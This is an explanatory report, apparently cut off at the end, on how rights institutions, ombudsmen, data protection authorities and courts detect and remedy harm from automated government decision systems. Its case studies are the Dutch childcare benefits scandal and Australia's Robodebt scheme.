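# How well human rights and equality bodies detect and remedy harm from automated decision systems

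## The institutions, their powers, and the steps in finding harm

Human rights institutions, equality bodies and ombudsmen, together called rights institutions, are independent public bodies that states set up to protect people against rights abuses, discrimination and bad administration. They now also have to deal with automated decision systems, which are software that makes decisions about people or influences the officials who make them. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) lists nine European countries, from Portugal to Sweden, whose welfare agencies are testing or rolling out such systems, and names fraud detection among the main uses.

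Two scandals drew attention to the harm that automated decision systems can cause. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused as many as 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, according to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *Written submission* (2022) to a United Nations review. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme charged welfare recipients with debts that many did not owe. Both countries already had rights institutions with legal powers to investigate.

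### Three kinds of rights institution

An equality body combats discrimination by helping victims, investigating, giving opinions or going to court. A few countries, mostly in north-western Europe, set one up in the 1960s and 1970s. The rest followed mainly because EU law obliged every member state to designate one, as Biagiotti (2025) recounts in *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Equality Bodies in the European Union*. That obligation came from the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually called the Racial Equality Directive. The directive required only that a body be able to assist victims, run surveys, and publish reports and recommendations, not that it be able to demand documents, decide cases or sue. Any further powers came from national law, so equality bodies in neighbouring countries can differ greatly, although two EU directives of 2024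 now raise the minimum.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights opened in 2012 and took over the powers of the older Equal Treatment Commission. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, classes it in the profile *Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* as both "tribunal-type" (it hears complaints and gives a reasoned verdict) and "promotion-type" (it advises, researches and campaigns). Under the *Netherlands Institute for Human Rights Act* (2011), a person who believes they have suffered discrimination can ask for an investigation. So can a works council, an association that represents the people concerned, anyone who has to decide a discrimination dispute, and an organisation that wants to know whether it is discriminating. The Institute can also investigate on its own initiative, but only to establish whether discrimination is taking place systematically.

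The institution can demand any information it reasonably needs and visit premises. Everyone must comply truthfully and in full, unless the answer would harm national security, breach a duty of official or professional secrecy, or expose the person or a close relative to prosecution. The secrecy exception could matter a lot when the files belong to a tax office.

The Institute's verdicts are not binding, and it cannot itself order anyone to pay. It can add recommendations to a verdict. It can also ask a court to declare the conduct unlawful, ban it, or order that its consequences be corrected, unless the person affected objects. The Act requires the Institute to drop a case when too much time has passed for it to reasonably investigate.

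A national human rights institution covers a wider subject than an equality body but has less power over individual cases. It is an independent, state-funded body that monitors and promotes human rights in general, following a model that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1993. The Dutch Institute is both a national human rights institution and an equality body. In its human rights role it chooses its own subjects, though a minister or either house of parliament can ask it in writing for advice on a bill. It has the same power to demand documents as in its equality role. It produces published reports or advice, which the minister must give it a chance to discuss, but does not issue decisions on individual cases.

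An ombudsman takes complaints about bad administration, whatever the cause. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who covers federal agencies, must investigate a complaint unless it falls outside the office's jurisdiction or the statute allows the office to decline it. The Ombudsman can also start an own-initiative investigation (called "own-motion" in Australia), typically when a problem looks systemic. *Complaining about Commonwealth Decision Making*, a guide on the legal-information service AustLII, explains that complaints are free and that the office does not take sides.

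The Commonwealth Ombudsman can demand documents and answers by written notice, and ask the Federal Court for an order against anyone who refuses. Legal advice to a minister or department is not exempt, but the Attorney-General can withhold cabinet deliberations by certificate. The Ombudsman can also ask the tribunal that reviews federal decisions for an advisory opinion. It investigates in private and must hear the agency before criticising it. The Ombudsman has no power to cancel a debt, but its final report can conclude that an action appears to have been contrary to law, or was unreasonable or unjust, and recommend a remedy. If the agency does too little, the Ombudsman can go to the Prime Minister and then to Parliament.

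### Courts, data protection authorities and royal commissions

Courts can bind both sides and award compensation, which rights institutions ordinarily cannot do, although some equality bodies issue binding decisions that courts can review. But a court has to wait for someone to bring a claim, and few people do. Biagiotti describes the number of discrimination cases before European judges as modest, and reports that equality bodies have commonly kept their own test litigation to a minimum because of the cost.

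A data protection authority supervises how organisations handle personal data. It examines whether the handling was lawful, which is separate from whether one group fared worse. The two can overlap, and the Dutch authority found that some of the tax office's automated risk profiling was both unlawful and discriminatory. Anyone can complain to a data protection authority about the use of their own data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority can issue binding orders and impose fines.

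An Austrian case that Xenidis describes shows that those orders can help people, but sometimes only after years of litigation. A phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the score, and the firm pleaded trade secrets. The information it did give her indicated very good credit, although the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as a bad risk. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in 2025 that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of which of her data the firm had used, and how.

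A royal commission is a temporary public inquiry into one subject. Under the current text of Australia's *Royal Commissions Act 1902* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2026), the Governor-General appoints the commissioners and fixes the subject. In practice the government of the day decides, and victims cannot start a commission. Commissioners can summon witnesses, take evidence on oath, and demand documents and written statements, and anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse risks two years in prison. The commissioners' recommendations do not bind the government, as the law firm Lander & Rogers points out, and they cannot award compensation. They usually work in public and can pass evidence to the police and other agencies.

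### Fixed rules and learned scores

Some automated decision systems are fixed-rule systems, which apply conditions that people wrote in advance. For example, a housing benefit program might stop payments as soon as a tenant's registered savings pass a limit. In a learned risk-scoring model, an algorithm finds which characteristics were associated with a known outcome in past cases. The resulting formula gives each new person a score, which officials use to decide whom to check or help. The Austrian employment service's prototype, the AMS algorithm, estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work so that case workers could decide who got support. Xenidis reports that researchers found it discriminated against single mothers and jobseekers with a migration background, among others.

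Investigators need to look for different things in different types of system. An error in a fixed rule affects everyone who meets the rule's conditions, and a lawyer can find it by comparing the rule with the statute. A learned model seldom contains a rule that can be compared with the law. Bias can enter the model through records of past cases. For example, if officials used to check immigrant families more often, the records will contain more detected errors among them. Bias can also enter through the choice of what to predict or the characteristics the makers offer as predictors. This bias is visible only in the results for many people. Simple rule-based software, however, may fall outside the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act, in which case bodies protecting fundamental rights could not use Article 77 of the Act to obtain documents about it.

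### Four steps from a signal to a finding

Before a rights institution can act on a harmful system, it has to receive some sign of a problem, obtain the evidence, find a pattern or an unlawful rule in that evidence, and attribute the harm to the system.

Complaints are a weak signal of harm from automated systems, because people complain about a decision, rarely about software they have never heard of, and many do not complain at all. In an EU survey cited in the 2024 equality body directive (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database), 71 per cent of respondents from ethnic or immigrant minorities knew of no organisation that supports victims of discrimination. Institutions also cannot reliably look up which systems are in use, because public registers are still patchy. Xenidis found that equality bodies often have to rely on journalists, specialist campaign groups and informal contacts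 for leads.

**Evidence.** Powers to obtain evidence vary, as the Dutch and Australian statutes illustrate. Public authorities must answer requests from Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman. Campaigners without such powers rely on freedom of information law. When French groups used it with the family benefits agency, the agency released the code of former risk models and a redacted list of variables. Sometimes the agency under investigation does not hold the evidence. Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts, and Xenidis thinks it is uncertain whether equality bodies can use the exceptions.

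When a system applies a fixed rule, investigators mainly need to determine whether the statute allows the calculation. Investigating a learned model is mainly statistical work, which involves comparing how often the system selects members of different groups, for instance with an odds ratio (the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another).

Harm can be hard to attribute to a score because an official usually decides how to act on it. An agency can argue that the software only suggested whom to look at, and that a person or a harsh statute caused the harm. This defence has become harder to sustain in data protection law. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision when the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. Investigators still have to establish from the files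 whether officials relied on a score that heavily.

### One letter, and what it can reveal

Suppose a city pays rent support to 10,000 households and uses a risk-scoring model to choose 1,000 of them for a fraud check, during which payments stop. Postcode weighs heavily in the model, and 2,000 of the households live in a district where most families have an immigrant background. The model selects 500 households in that district and 500 of the 8,000 elsewhere, so households in the district are selected at four times the rate of the others (25 per cent against 6.25 per cent).

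A mother in the district gets a letter saying that the city is checking her file. She would have got the same letter after a tip-off, a random draw or a mistake on her own form, so it doesn't show why the city chose her. If she asks ten neighbours and finds that two also got the letter, she has still learned little. Even if the city had picked 10 per cent of households at random, about a quarter of groups of ten would include two or more selected households.

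Complaints may not expose it either. If one in a hundred of the selected households complains to the ombudsman, ten complaints arrive, five from the district and five from elsewhere. That split looks even unless the staff ask how many households live in each place, and they may well settle all ten complaints by getting the payments restored, without ever asking. Proving it requires a table of every household by district, selected or not, which only the city can draw up.

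Xenidis describes this with a term from the philosophers Milano and Prunkl, "epistemic fragmentation", which means that automated systems isolate people from one another so that they cannot compare experiences. In *The role of European equality bodies to address algorithmic discrimination*, Capellà Ricart (2024) argues that equality bodies can take the burden of detection off the victim because they gather information from many people at once. The example of the invented city suggests a limit to that argument. Pooling complaints tells an institution how many people were unhappy, but it also needs to know how many people are in each group. It can get that number only if it has the power to demand data and decides to use it.

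### Discrimination, proxies and who has to prove what

Under the Racial Equality Directive, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable position because of their racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means using a rule or practice that looks neutral but puts people of a certain origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule or practice is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Other EU directives apply the same two concepts to sex, disability, age, religion or belief, and sexual orientation, though not in every area of life.

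The invented city's model used postcode as a proxy for ethnic origin, which nobody had entered. A proxy is a permitted data item that stands in for a protected characteristic. Xenidis expects that courts will probably treat most proxies as indirect discrimination, except where the proxy is so tightly bound to the characteristic that the two cannot be separated. This distinction matters because EU law allows only a short closed list of excuses for direct discrimination. For indirect discrimination, the city can argue that it has a legitimate aim, and preventing fraud surely is one. The dispute is then about necessity, including whether the model finds more wrongful payments than a random check would and how much accuracy the city would lose by leaving postcode out. The directive also does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, so an agency that scores people by passport may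 fall outside it, unless national law goes further.

Ordinarily the person who brings a claim has to prove it. In discrimination cases, the burden of proof shifts to the other side if the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. National rules may allow statistics to be used to establish those facts. The mother would have a good chance of raising that presumption with the city's table, but without it she has only a letter. She therefore needs the city's data before she can make the city explain it. Xenidis adds that some national courts set a high threshold for the presumption in any case.

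In 2022 the European Commission proposed a partial solution, an AI liability directive that would have let courts order disclosure and presume a breach if the defendant refused. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Some threshold for shifting the burden of proof does seem reasonable, since almost any selection tool will produce some difference between groups, and without a threshold defendants would have to justify nearly every tool. But when claimants can meet the threshold only with the defendant's records, defendants benefit from withholding them. An equality body with the power to demand documents can overcome this by obtaining the records. Member states need not shift the burden where the court or body investigates the facts itself, as a tribunal-type equality body does, and much then depends on how thoroughly it investigates.

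### Harm that falls on everyone

The city could instead have used a fixed rule that cancelled support whenever a tenant's savings exceeded the limit for a single day, even though the statute required a full month. Every cancellation under that rule would be unlawful, but the district might fare no worse than the rest of the city. A comparison between groups would then show no disparity, and an equality body might have no case. Robodebt mainly caused harm of this type. It used income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over fortnights to infer what they had earned in each, regardless of who they were.

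Mandates follow this line, and some are narrower. De Vries, in *Bodies for the promotion of equal treatment*, summarises the Dutch Institute's discrimination mandate as covering roughly employment and goods and services. Capellà Ricart notes that physical injury, loss of privacy and mass surveillance by AI systems fall outside the role of equality bodies and have to be dealt with elsewhere. Poverty is a borderline case. A bad rule in a welfare system harms poor people almost by definition, but the EU's equality directives do not include poverty among their grounds. The European Convention on Human Rights, however, has an open list that includes "property" and "other status".

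An ombudsman can take up the one-day savings rule without comparing groups, because the ombudsman only has to find bad administration. An equality body could also treat the rule as indirect discrimination if people with disabilities tend to receive back-payments in lump sums, because the rule would then affect them more often.

### Measuring delay

Five dates are enough to judge whether an institution acted in time: when the harm began, when someone first raised the alarm, when an official body made a finding, when the practice stopped, and when people received a remedy. The last four are measured in months from the first. Suppose a city switched on a harmful model in March 2018 and a local reporter wrote about it in September 2019. The city switched it off in January 2021, the equality body published its finding that June, and the first compensation was paid in June 2023. The intervals are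 then 18 months to the alarm, 34 to the end of the practice, 39 to the finding and 63 to the remedy.

Harm starts when the first person suffers a wrong decision, which may be long after the agency bought the software. A warning counts as the alarm no matter who gave it, even if it was an official's internal memo that went unanswered. A finding counts only if it comes from a body with the legal authority to make one, such as a court, a data protection authority, a rights institution or a royal commission. A practice ends when the agency stops applying it to people, which can be later than the press release announcing its end.

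The time it took for someone to raise the alarm mostly reflects how visible the harm was, so it is hard to blame on any one institution. The time from alarm to finding, 21 months in the invented city, is a fairer test of the institutions, at least when counted from the day they heard about the harm. The city's dates also show that a practice can stop before any official finding, so an institution should not get credit for ending it merely because its report came out around the same time.

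The date of the remedy is the hardest to determine, because compensation schemes pay people over years. Using the first payment makes the government look faster than it was, and the last payment may never be made. In March 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights was still reporting significant delays in compensation for victims of the childcare benefits affair.

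## Netherlands, 2013 to 2020: childcare benefit complaints and the missed pattern

The five dates are harder to determine for the Dutch childcare benefits affair than for the invented city, because three practices harmed parents at once. The tax office reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small errors. Its fraud team stopped payments to entire groups of parents. From 2013, a risk-scoring model also selected individual applications for checking, partly by nationality. These practices began and ended at different times, and different people uncovered them.

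### A small error and a large debt

The Dutch state pays working and studying parents part of what they spend on registered childcare, from 33.3 per cent for families on high incomes to 96 per cent for those on low ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The benefits department of the tax office has run the scheme since 2005. It pays in advance, based on parents' expected income and use of care, and works out the correct amount after the year ends. Parents must then be able to show how many hours of care they had, what it cost, and that they paid every invoice in full, including the share the benefit does not cover.

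The department's computer system was inadequate from the start, and in 2006 almost a million people waited months for their money. Politicians then wanted the advances paid quickly, without prior checks, according to *The Childcare Benefit Scandal*, exhibition texts from the Belasting & Douane Museum (the Dutch tax and customs museum). When the department settled its accounts in 2008, it found that half of all applicants had received too much, and the first large recoveries followed.

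The tax office read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who failed one condition lost the whole benefit. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on the childcare contract could be enough. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €12,000 and her income entitled her to 90 per cent of that, or €10,800. She had to pay the other €1,200 herself but paid only €1,100. If the office had left the unpaid €100 out of her costs, she would have had to repay €90. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she had to repay the full €10,800. Parents on low incomes received larger benefits and so ran up larger debts. Parents whom officials had marked as fraudsters and who had to repay more than €3,000 also got the label "intent or gross negligence" without any check, which barred them from paying in instalments.

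Some of the worst debts arose before the model and the fraud team existed. In 2009 a single mother of three, Ms Gonçalves Tavares, received a demand for €125,000. It later emerged that a fraudulent childcare organisation had been looking after her children. In 2010 members of parliament asked whether the state could recover such money from the fraudsters instead of the parents. The minister of social affairs replied that applicants were responsible for their own applications, and that parents could go to court.

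### Inside the risk-scoring model

In 2013 the press reported that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The museum puts the sum at 0.05 per cent of all benefits paid, but the political reaction was fierce. In May 2013 the state secretary for finance announced measures against benefit fraud, including risk profiles, as a successor later recalled in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

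The best account of the model that followed is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020), by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. It draws on scorecards, training results, letters and interviews with staff. The benefits department trained the model on past applications that it had classed as correct or incorrect. The model compared these applications on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare, and training produced a scorecard that gave points for each indicator.

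Each month the model used a scorecard to give every new application and change a score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher it scored. Staff then checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One employee told the authority that they checked the 100 highest, while the department had written that it checked, in principle, everything above 0.8 and then the next highest.

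The official who received a flagged file could not see which indicators had produced the score. The official might check the data without contacting the parent, or ask for contracts and invoices, and either check could delay payment of the advance. An official who didn't know that nationality had contributed to the score could not allow for it or tell the parent.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The May 2018 scorecard gave eight points for one value of the nationality field, eight for a missing or unknown nationality, and minus one for the other value. The department's director said that not being Dutch raised the risk score, but never enough by itself to produce a high one. The model counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch.

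Nationality is relevant to the scheme, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it treated being foreign as a sign of error without testing whether the parent qualified. The tax office said that it had used the nationality indicator since 2013, but the authority could confirm this only from March 2016, because nobody had documented the earlier training. The department dropped the indicator in October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. No outside body had yet ruled on the practice.

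### The fraud team

The tax office set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) in 2013 to catch "facilitators", people who organise fraud through other people's applications. In childcare, CAF mostly investigated childminding agencies, which arrange care in private homes. Its investigations started from tips, for example from the police or the municipal health service. Staff then pulled the records of every parent connected with the tip, including their nationalities, and summarised them in a "quick scan". The tax office said that a group of parents from one milieu, sharing family ties, a neighbourhood or a nationality, could be a sign of organised abuse.

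In 2014 the benefits department twice searched for all applicants of a single nationality. The first search began with a tip that 120 to 150 income tax returns, all filed from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, contained false deductions for charitable gifts. Investigators suspected that someone was exploiting Ghanaians, so the people in the files were possible victims. The department still listed all 6,047 people with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for childcare benefit. Its own quick scan concluded that location was a more likely explanation than nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens never learned why such a small tip had led to such a wide search. The second search found 363 Bulgarian applicants. The department judged 246 of them risky and decided to send them letters about their claims.

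According to the tax office, CAF did not use the model to choose its cases, though it sometimes looked up the scores of parents it was already investigating. The harm CAF did came from officials' decisions to stop the benefits of all clients of an agency they suspected.

### How much the algorithm mattered

Amnesty International sees the model as racial profiling by design. It argues that whoever chose nationality as a risk factor assumed foreigners were more likely to cheat, and that nobody could challenge this assumption because officials could not inspect the self-learning software. It also connects the model to the recovery rule. The model gave foreign parents higher scores, the rule hit poor parents hardest, and many parents were both foreign and poor. But Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and says that not all the harm resulted from the discriminatory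 practices it describes.

Others see the law and its enforcement as the main cause. Alex Brenninkmeijer, a former National Ombudsman, argued in a law journal that the safeguards of the rule of law had failed (Brenninkmeijer, 2021). He wrote that the tax office could create its own legal order and frustrate parents' access to the courts, an explanation that did not rely on an algorithm.

The evidence on the scale of the harm favours this second view. The large recoveries began around 2008, five years before the model. If officials took 100 files a month from the model, they took 1,200 a year, while 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by mid-2021. This comparison is rough, because the department also described officials taking every file that scored above 0.8, which would allow for more. A high score led first to a check and perhaps a delayed payment. The all-or-nothing rule could then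 turn a mistake found in that check into a debt of many thousands of euros.

Amnesty has the stronger case on discrimination. The model's assumption about foreigners was applied to every application, every month, whereas the CAF searches were occasional. The model may also have picked up earlier suspicion of foreigners from the records of past checks, but nobody can now test that because its training before 2016 is undocumented.

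### The Ombudsman and the 232 families

Dadim, a childminding agency, was CAF's eleventh case. In November 2013 inspectors visited twenty of its childminders and found missing or doubtful timesheets. In May 2014 they examined the agency's books and again had questions, but reached no conclusion about any family. On 9 July 2014 the benefits department recorded a decision to end the benefit of every parent at the agency from 1 September. It then reclaimed what most of them had received earlier that year and, in many cases, in 2012 or 2013. The agency's director began complaining in October 2014. The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran the agency, took the matter to the courts and, in February 2016, to the National Ombudsman.

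The Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published the findings on 9 August 2017 in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"; Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017). The report uses the agency's figure of 232 families, which the benefits department would neither confirm nor deny. By law, the department must ask for documents, remind the parent if they do not arrive, suspend payment if there are concrete grounds for suspicion, and end the benefit only after establishing that the parent has no right to it. Here it ended the benefit first, asked for documents afterwards, and skipped the reminder and the suspension. It told the Ombudsman that it had wanted to deny parents the chance to "create" evidence.

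The later steps were no fairer. Letters did not tell parents which documents were missing, and the first letter did not mention the right to object. The computer system rejected new applications with a start date of 1 September. According to the department, it accepted those starting from 2 September, but the department deliberately did not disclose this. Parents filed 390 objections, and the department missed the legal deadline for 160 of them, by eighteen months on average. By November 2016 it had decided 344 objections and upheld 51 per cent of them. Van Zutphen concluded that the department had in effect declared all 232 families guilty in advance.

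He recommended that the department follow the statutory procedure, tell parents exactly which evidence was missing, apologise and offer compensation, and recheck rejected objections within three months against a new court ruling.

The Ombudsman made this strong finding of unfair treatment eighteen months after the complaint. He investigated whether the department had treated these parents properly when it stopped their benefits and handled their objections. He did not examine the parents' nationalities, whether the tax office had recorded them, or how officials and software selected people to investigate. The only software he examined was the blocked application form. The lawyer had complained about the slow handling of objections and the mass stop, which the Ombudsman could assess without answering those questions. One available lead did point to them, because the agency had discovered in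 2016 that the tax office kept parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet, as the tax news service Nextens later reported. The Ombudsman had also just criticised the same department for making 3,745 families wait months for another child benefit, and he called the resemblance worrying.

In its reply of 7 November 2017, the Dutch tax office (Belastingdienst, 2017) conceded that the balance had shifted too far towards fighting abuse. In response to the first recommendation, it said that it had followed the proper procedure since July 2016 and would apologise case by case, for instance when a parent won an objection or appeal. It offered lenient treatment of deadlines and repayments but no general payment for the distress, and told parents who had suffered losses to file a claim. It maintained that about half of the parents had no right to the benefit even after reassessment.

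The Ombudsman could not compel anything more. Two years later he learned that the department had not been sending the compulsory reminders, so its assurance about procedure had been false in at least one respect. He wrote to ask why it had told him otherwise (Nationale ombudsman, 2019). Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits department, had gone further than the Ombudsman, and earlier. In March 2017 she wrote in a memo that the group stop was unlawful and that the parents should receive compensation as a group. Her superiors did not act on the memo.

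### Why the judges agreed with the tax office

Parents who went to court usually lost. The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, applied the all-or-nothing line from 2011 until October 2019, according to *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire* on the legal news site Advocatie. The Division read the statute as not allowing it to reduce the amount a parent had to repay because of the effect on the family. If a parent could not prove all the costs, the size of the debt followed automatically, and judges did not weigh whether it was proportionate.

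In March 2017 the court ruled for one Dadim parent, and the Ombudsman wanted that ruling applied to the others. The court held that the tax office had ignored the rules on suspending payments, and it restored the benefit for January to August 2014. Because this parent had paid the full cost of care for those months, the ruling corrected the stopping of payments but did not address the all-or-nothing rule.

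Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration at Groningen, argued in Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* that the statute did not oblige the tax office to reclaim everything, and so did not oblige judges to approve full recovery. The Division itself accepted this in October 2019, when it ruled that the office had to weigh the consequences for parents. Since the statute had not changed, the reversal is good evidence that the Division could have adopted the milder reading earlier.

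The judges took time to accept blame. After a parliamentary committee criticised the courts in December 2020, the Division's chair, van Ettekoven (2021), called it decidedly unusual for such a committee to judge the highest administrative court on points of law. The Division then reviewed its cases and concluded in the Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021) that it could and should have changed course earlier, had failed to give parents the legal protection they were due, and owed them an apology.

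Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the data protection authority, separately told the broadcaster NOS that the court had apparently never noticed how many appellants held two nationalities, and that with so many people involved it should have. A judge hearing one appeal about one family's invoices has no reason to look at nationality. The court heard all the appeals over eight years, so it was better placed than any parent to see a pattern, but only if someone there compared the files. González Pérez added that the tax office had withheld documents from her clients, so the files were incomplete.

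### The question about nationality

In April 2017, the data protection authority received a tip that the tax office kept the second nationalities of Dutch parents in spreadsheets and checked foreign parents more often. It received a similar tip in July. Nextens traced the complaints to the Eindhoven agency and to a nursery in Almere, where half the parents had lost their benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin.

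When the authority asked the tax office, it replied in July 2017 that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select them for extra checks. At the time, the model scored every application on whether the parent was Dutch. Almost two years later, in April 2019, the director of the benefits department admitted that the first statement had been wrong and the second not quite complete.

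In February 2018 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the department's risk profiles, which his first investigation had not examined. The department assured him that it did not select people for having a second nationality or a migration background. This was true of the model, but the model did distinguish between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. He dropped the inquiry in December 2018, apparently because of the public debate, and the government told the Tweede Kamer that he would study citizens' experience of risk profiling instead. His inquiry still helped indirectly, because the data protection authority had asked for the documents he had obtained and learned from them that second nationalities were still in the benefits system.

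By then, journalists and MPs were also applying pressure. From late 2018, Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws published a series of revelations, and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt, Renske Leijten and Farid Azarkan kept questioning ministers. In the 2018–2019 session, one MP told the Tweede Kamer that an apology had taken five years, six sets of parliamentary questions and reports from both the Ombudsman and the Children's Ombudsman.

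The authority's inspectors first visited the department on 25 April 2019, two years after the first tip. Staff had requested monthly counts of applicants by nationality from July 2013, but by the time of the visit the employee responsible had deleted the results, citing the GDPR. In January 2020 the system still held a second nationality for 110,000 Dutch citizens, of whom 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit.

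In July 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the tax office had broken data protection law in three ways: it had kept the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, used nationality in the model, and used nationality to search for organised fraud. It held that the last two were also discriminatory, because the tax office had distinguished by nationality without an objective justification. The authority could establish this from the scorecards and search requests, without showing how many foreign parents had lost money as a result. Parents who wanted compensation for discrimination would still need to know that number.

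The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) issued the first fine in a decision dated 25 November 2021. The IT news site Computable reported that the fine was €2.75 million and was imposed on the minister of finance. In 2022 the authority fined the tax office another €3.7 million over the FSV, a register of suspected fraudsters that the office had shut down in February 2020. Both fines were paid by one part of the state to another, and none of the money went to parents.

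### Two parliamentary inquiries

The lower house appointed a committee in July 2020 to question ministers and officials. The committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), on 17 December. It found that the tax office had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it also blamed the legislature and the courts. It concluded that parents had stood no chance for years because nobody looked at their individual circumstances. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

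A second committee, led by the Socialist MP Michiel van Nispen, examined fraud policy more widely and reported in 2024. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, the committee found that several government services had registered nationality as a risk factor, that MPs had voted for bad laws, and that the press had exaggerated the Bulgarian fraud. The committee wanted the data protection authority's budget raised to €100 million and warned that the patterns behind the scandal persisted.

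The dates for the three harms differ considerably:

| Harm | Began | First alarm | Official finding | Practice stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing recovery | Large recoveries from about 2008 | 2010, questions in parliament | October 2019, Council of State | October 2019 |
| Group stop at Dadim | September 2014 | October 2014, the agency's director | March 2017, Council of State; August 2017, Ombudsman | July 2016, according to the tax office |
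| Nationality in the risk-scoring model | 2013, according to the tax office; documented from March 2016 | April 2017, tip to the data protection authority | July 2020, data protection authority | October 2018 |

The data protection authority took 39 months to get from a tip to a finding, more than twice as long as the Ombudsman took in the Dadim case. By then the department had removed the indicator. The recovery rule remained in place for nine years after the first warning about it, although it had never been secret. The state took its first steps towards a general compensation scheme only in 2020.

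### The equality body's absence

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) could have opened its own investigation at any time during these years. Amnesty International lists citizens, whistle-blowers, lawyers, politicians, journalists and the National Ombudsman as those who raised the alarm. The Belasting & Douane Museum's account of how the scandal came out names much the same groups. Neither account mentions the Institute or any investigation it made of the benefits department before 2021. The Institute cited the findings of the parliamentary committee, the government's audit service, the data protection authority and the accountants PwC as background to its later statistical study.

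The equality body might have missed the case for several reasons. Most parents complained about stopped payments and lost receipts, which seem like matters for an ombudsman. Those who suspected profiling had found a spreadsheet of personal data and took it to the data protection regulator. Equality law was also hard to apply, because under the Racial Equality Directive someone would have had to show that nationality was a proxy for ethnic origin. But the nursery in Almere had already noticed that nearly all the parents losing their benefit were of foreign origin. An equality body could have followed this up, and an institution with the power to demand records could have asked the tax office for the figures on other parents.

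## Australia, 2015 to 2019: Robodebt and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Unlike the Dutch Ombudsman, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman directly investigated an automated decision system, Robodebt, in early 2017, a few months after it went into full operation. Robodebt's defect lay in a fixed rule, so it should have been easier to find than a biased score. Some of the Ombudsman's staff suspected that the rule was unlawful, but the office still published a report that ministers used to defend the scheme for another two and a half years.

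### How averaging created a debt

The Department of Human Services ran welfare payments through its agency Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy behind them.

Under the Social Security Act, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings to Centrelink during the year, while employers gave the tax office only an annual total and a period of employment, which could be the whole financial year. Human Services had matched the two sets of records for years, and its staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches annually. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if that did not resolve the mismatch, require the employer to supply more exact pay information.

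Robodebt cut out most of that work. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme described the new process in an overview, reprinted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. Human Services planned to have recipients go online to explain 866,857 mismatches from the three financial years to mid-2013. If a recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the software applied income averaging. It divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the employer's period, recalculated the benefit for each one, and treated any excess as a debt. It could also add a 10 per cent penalty.

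Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit. She earns nothing in that time and reports this truthfully. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights, giving an income of A$1,000 in each, including those when she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, an income of A$1,000 reduces it by A$450. Over the 13 fortnights on benefit, the software calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850. With the penalty, she gets a demand for A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

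If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, all before her claim, and found no debt. Averaging would also have given the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It gave wrong answers for people with irregular work, which many people on benefits have.

To clear the debt, the woman would have to prove what she had earned, possibly five years earlier. The department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to use the website. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Others logged in and confirmed the annual total because it was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it. By 27 January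 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of everyone who had been through the online system.

### The scale of the scheme

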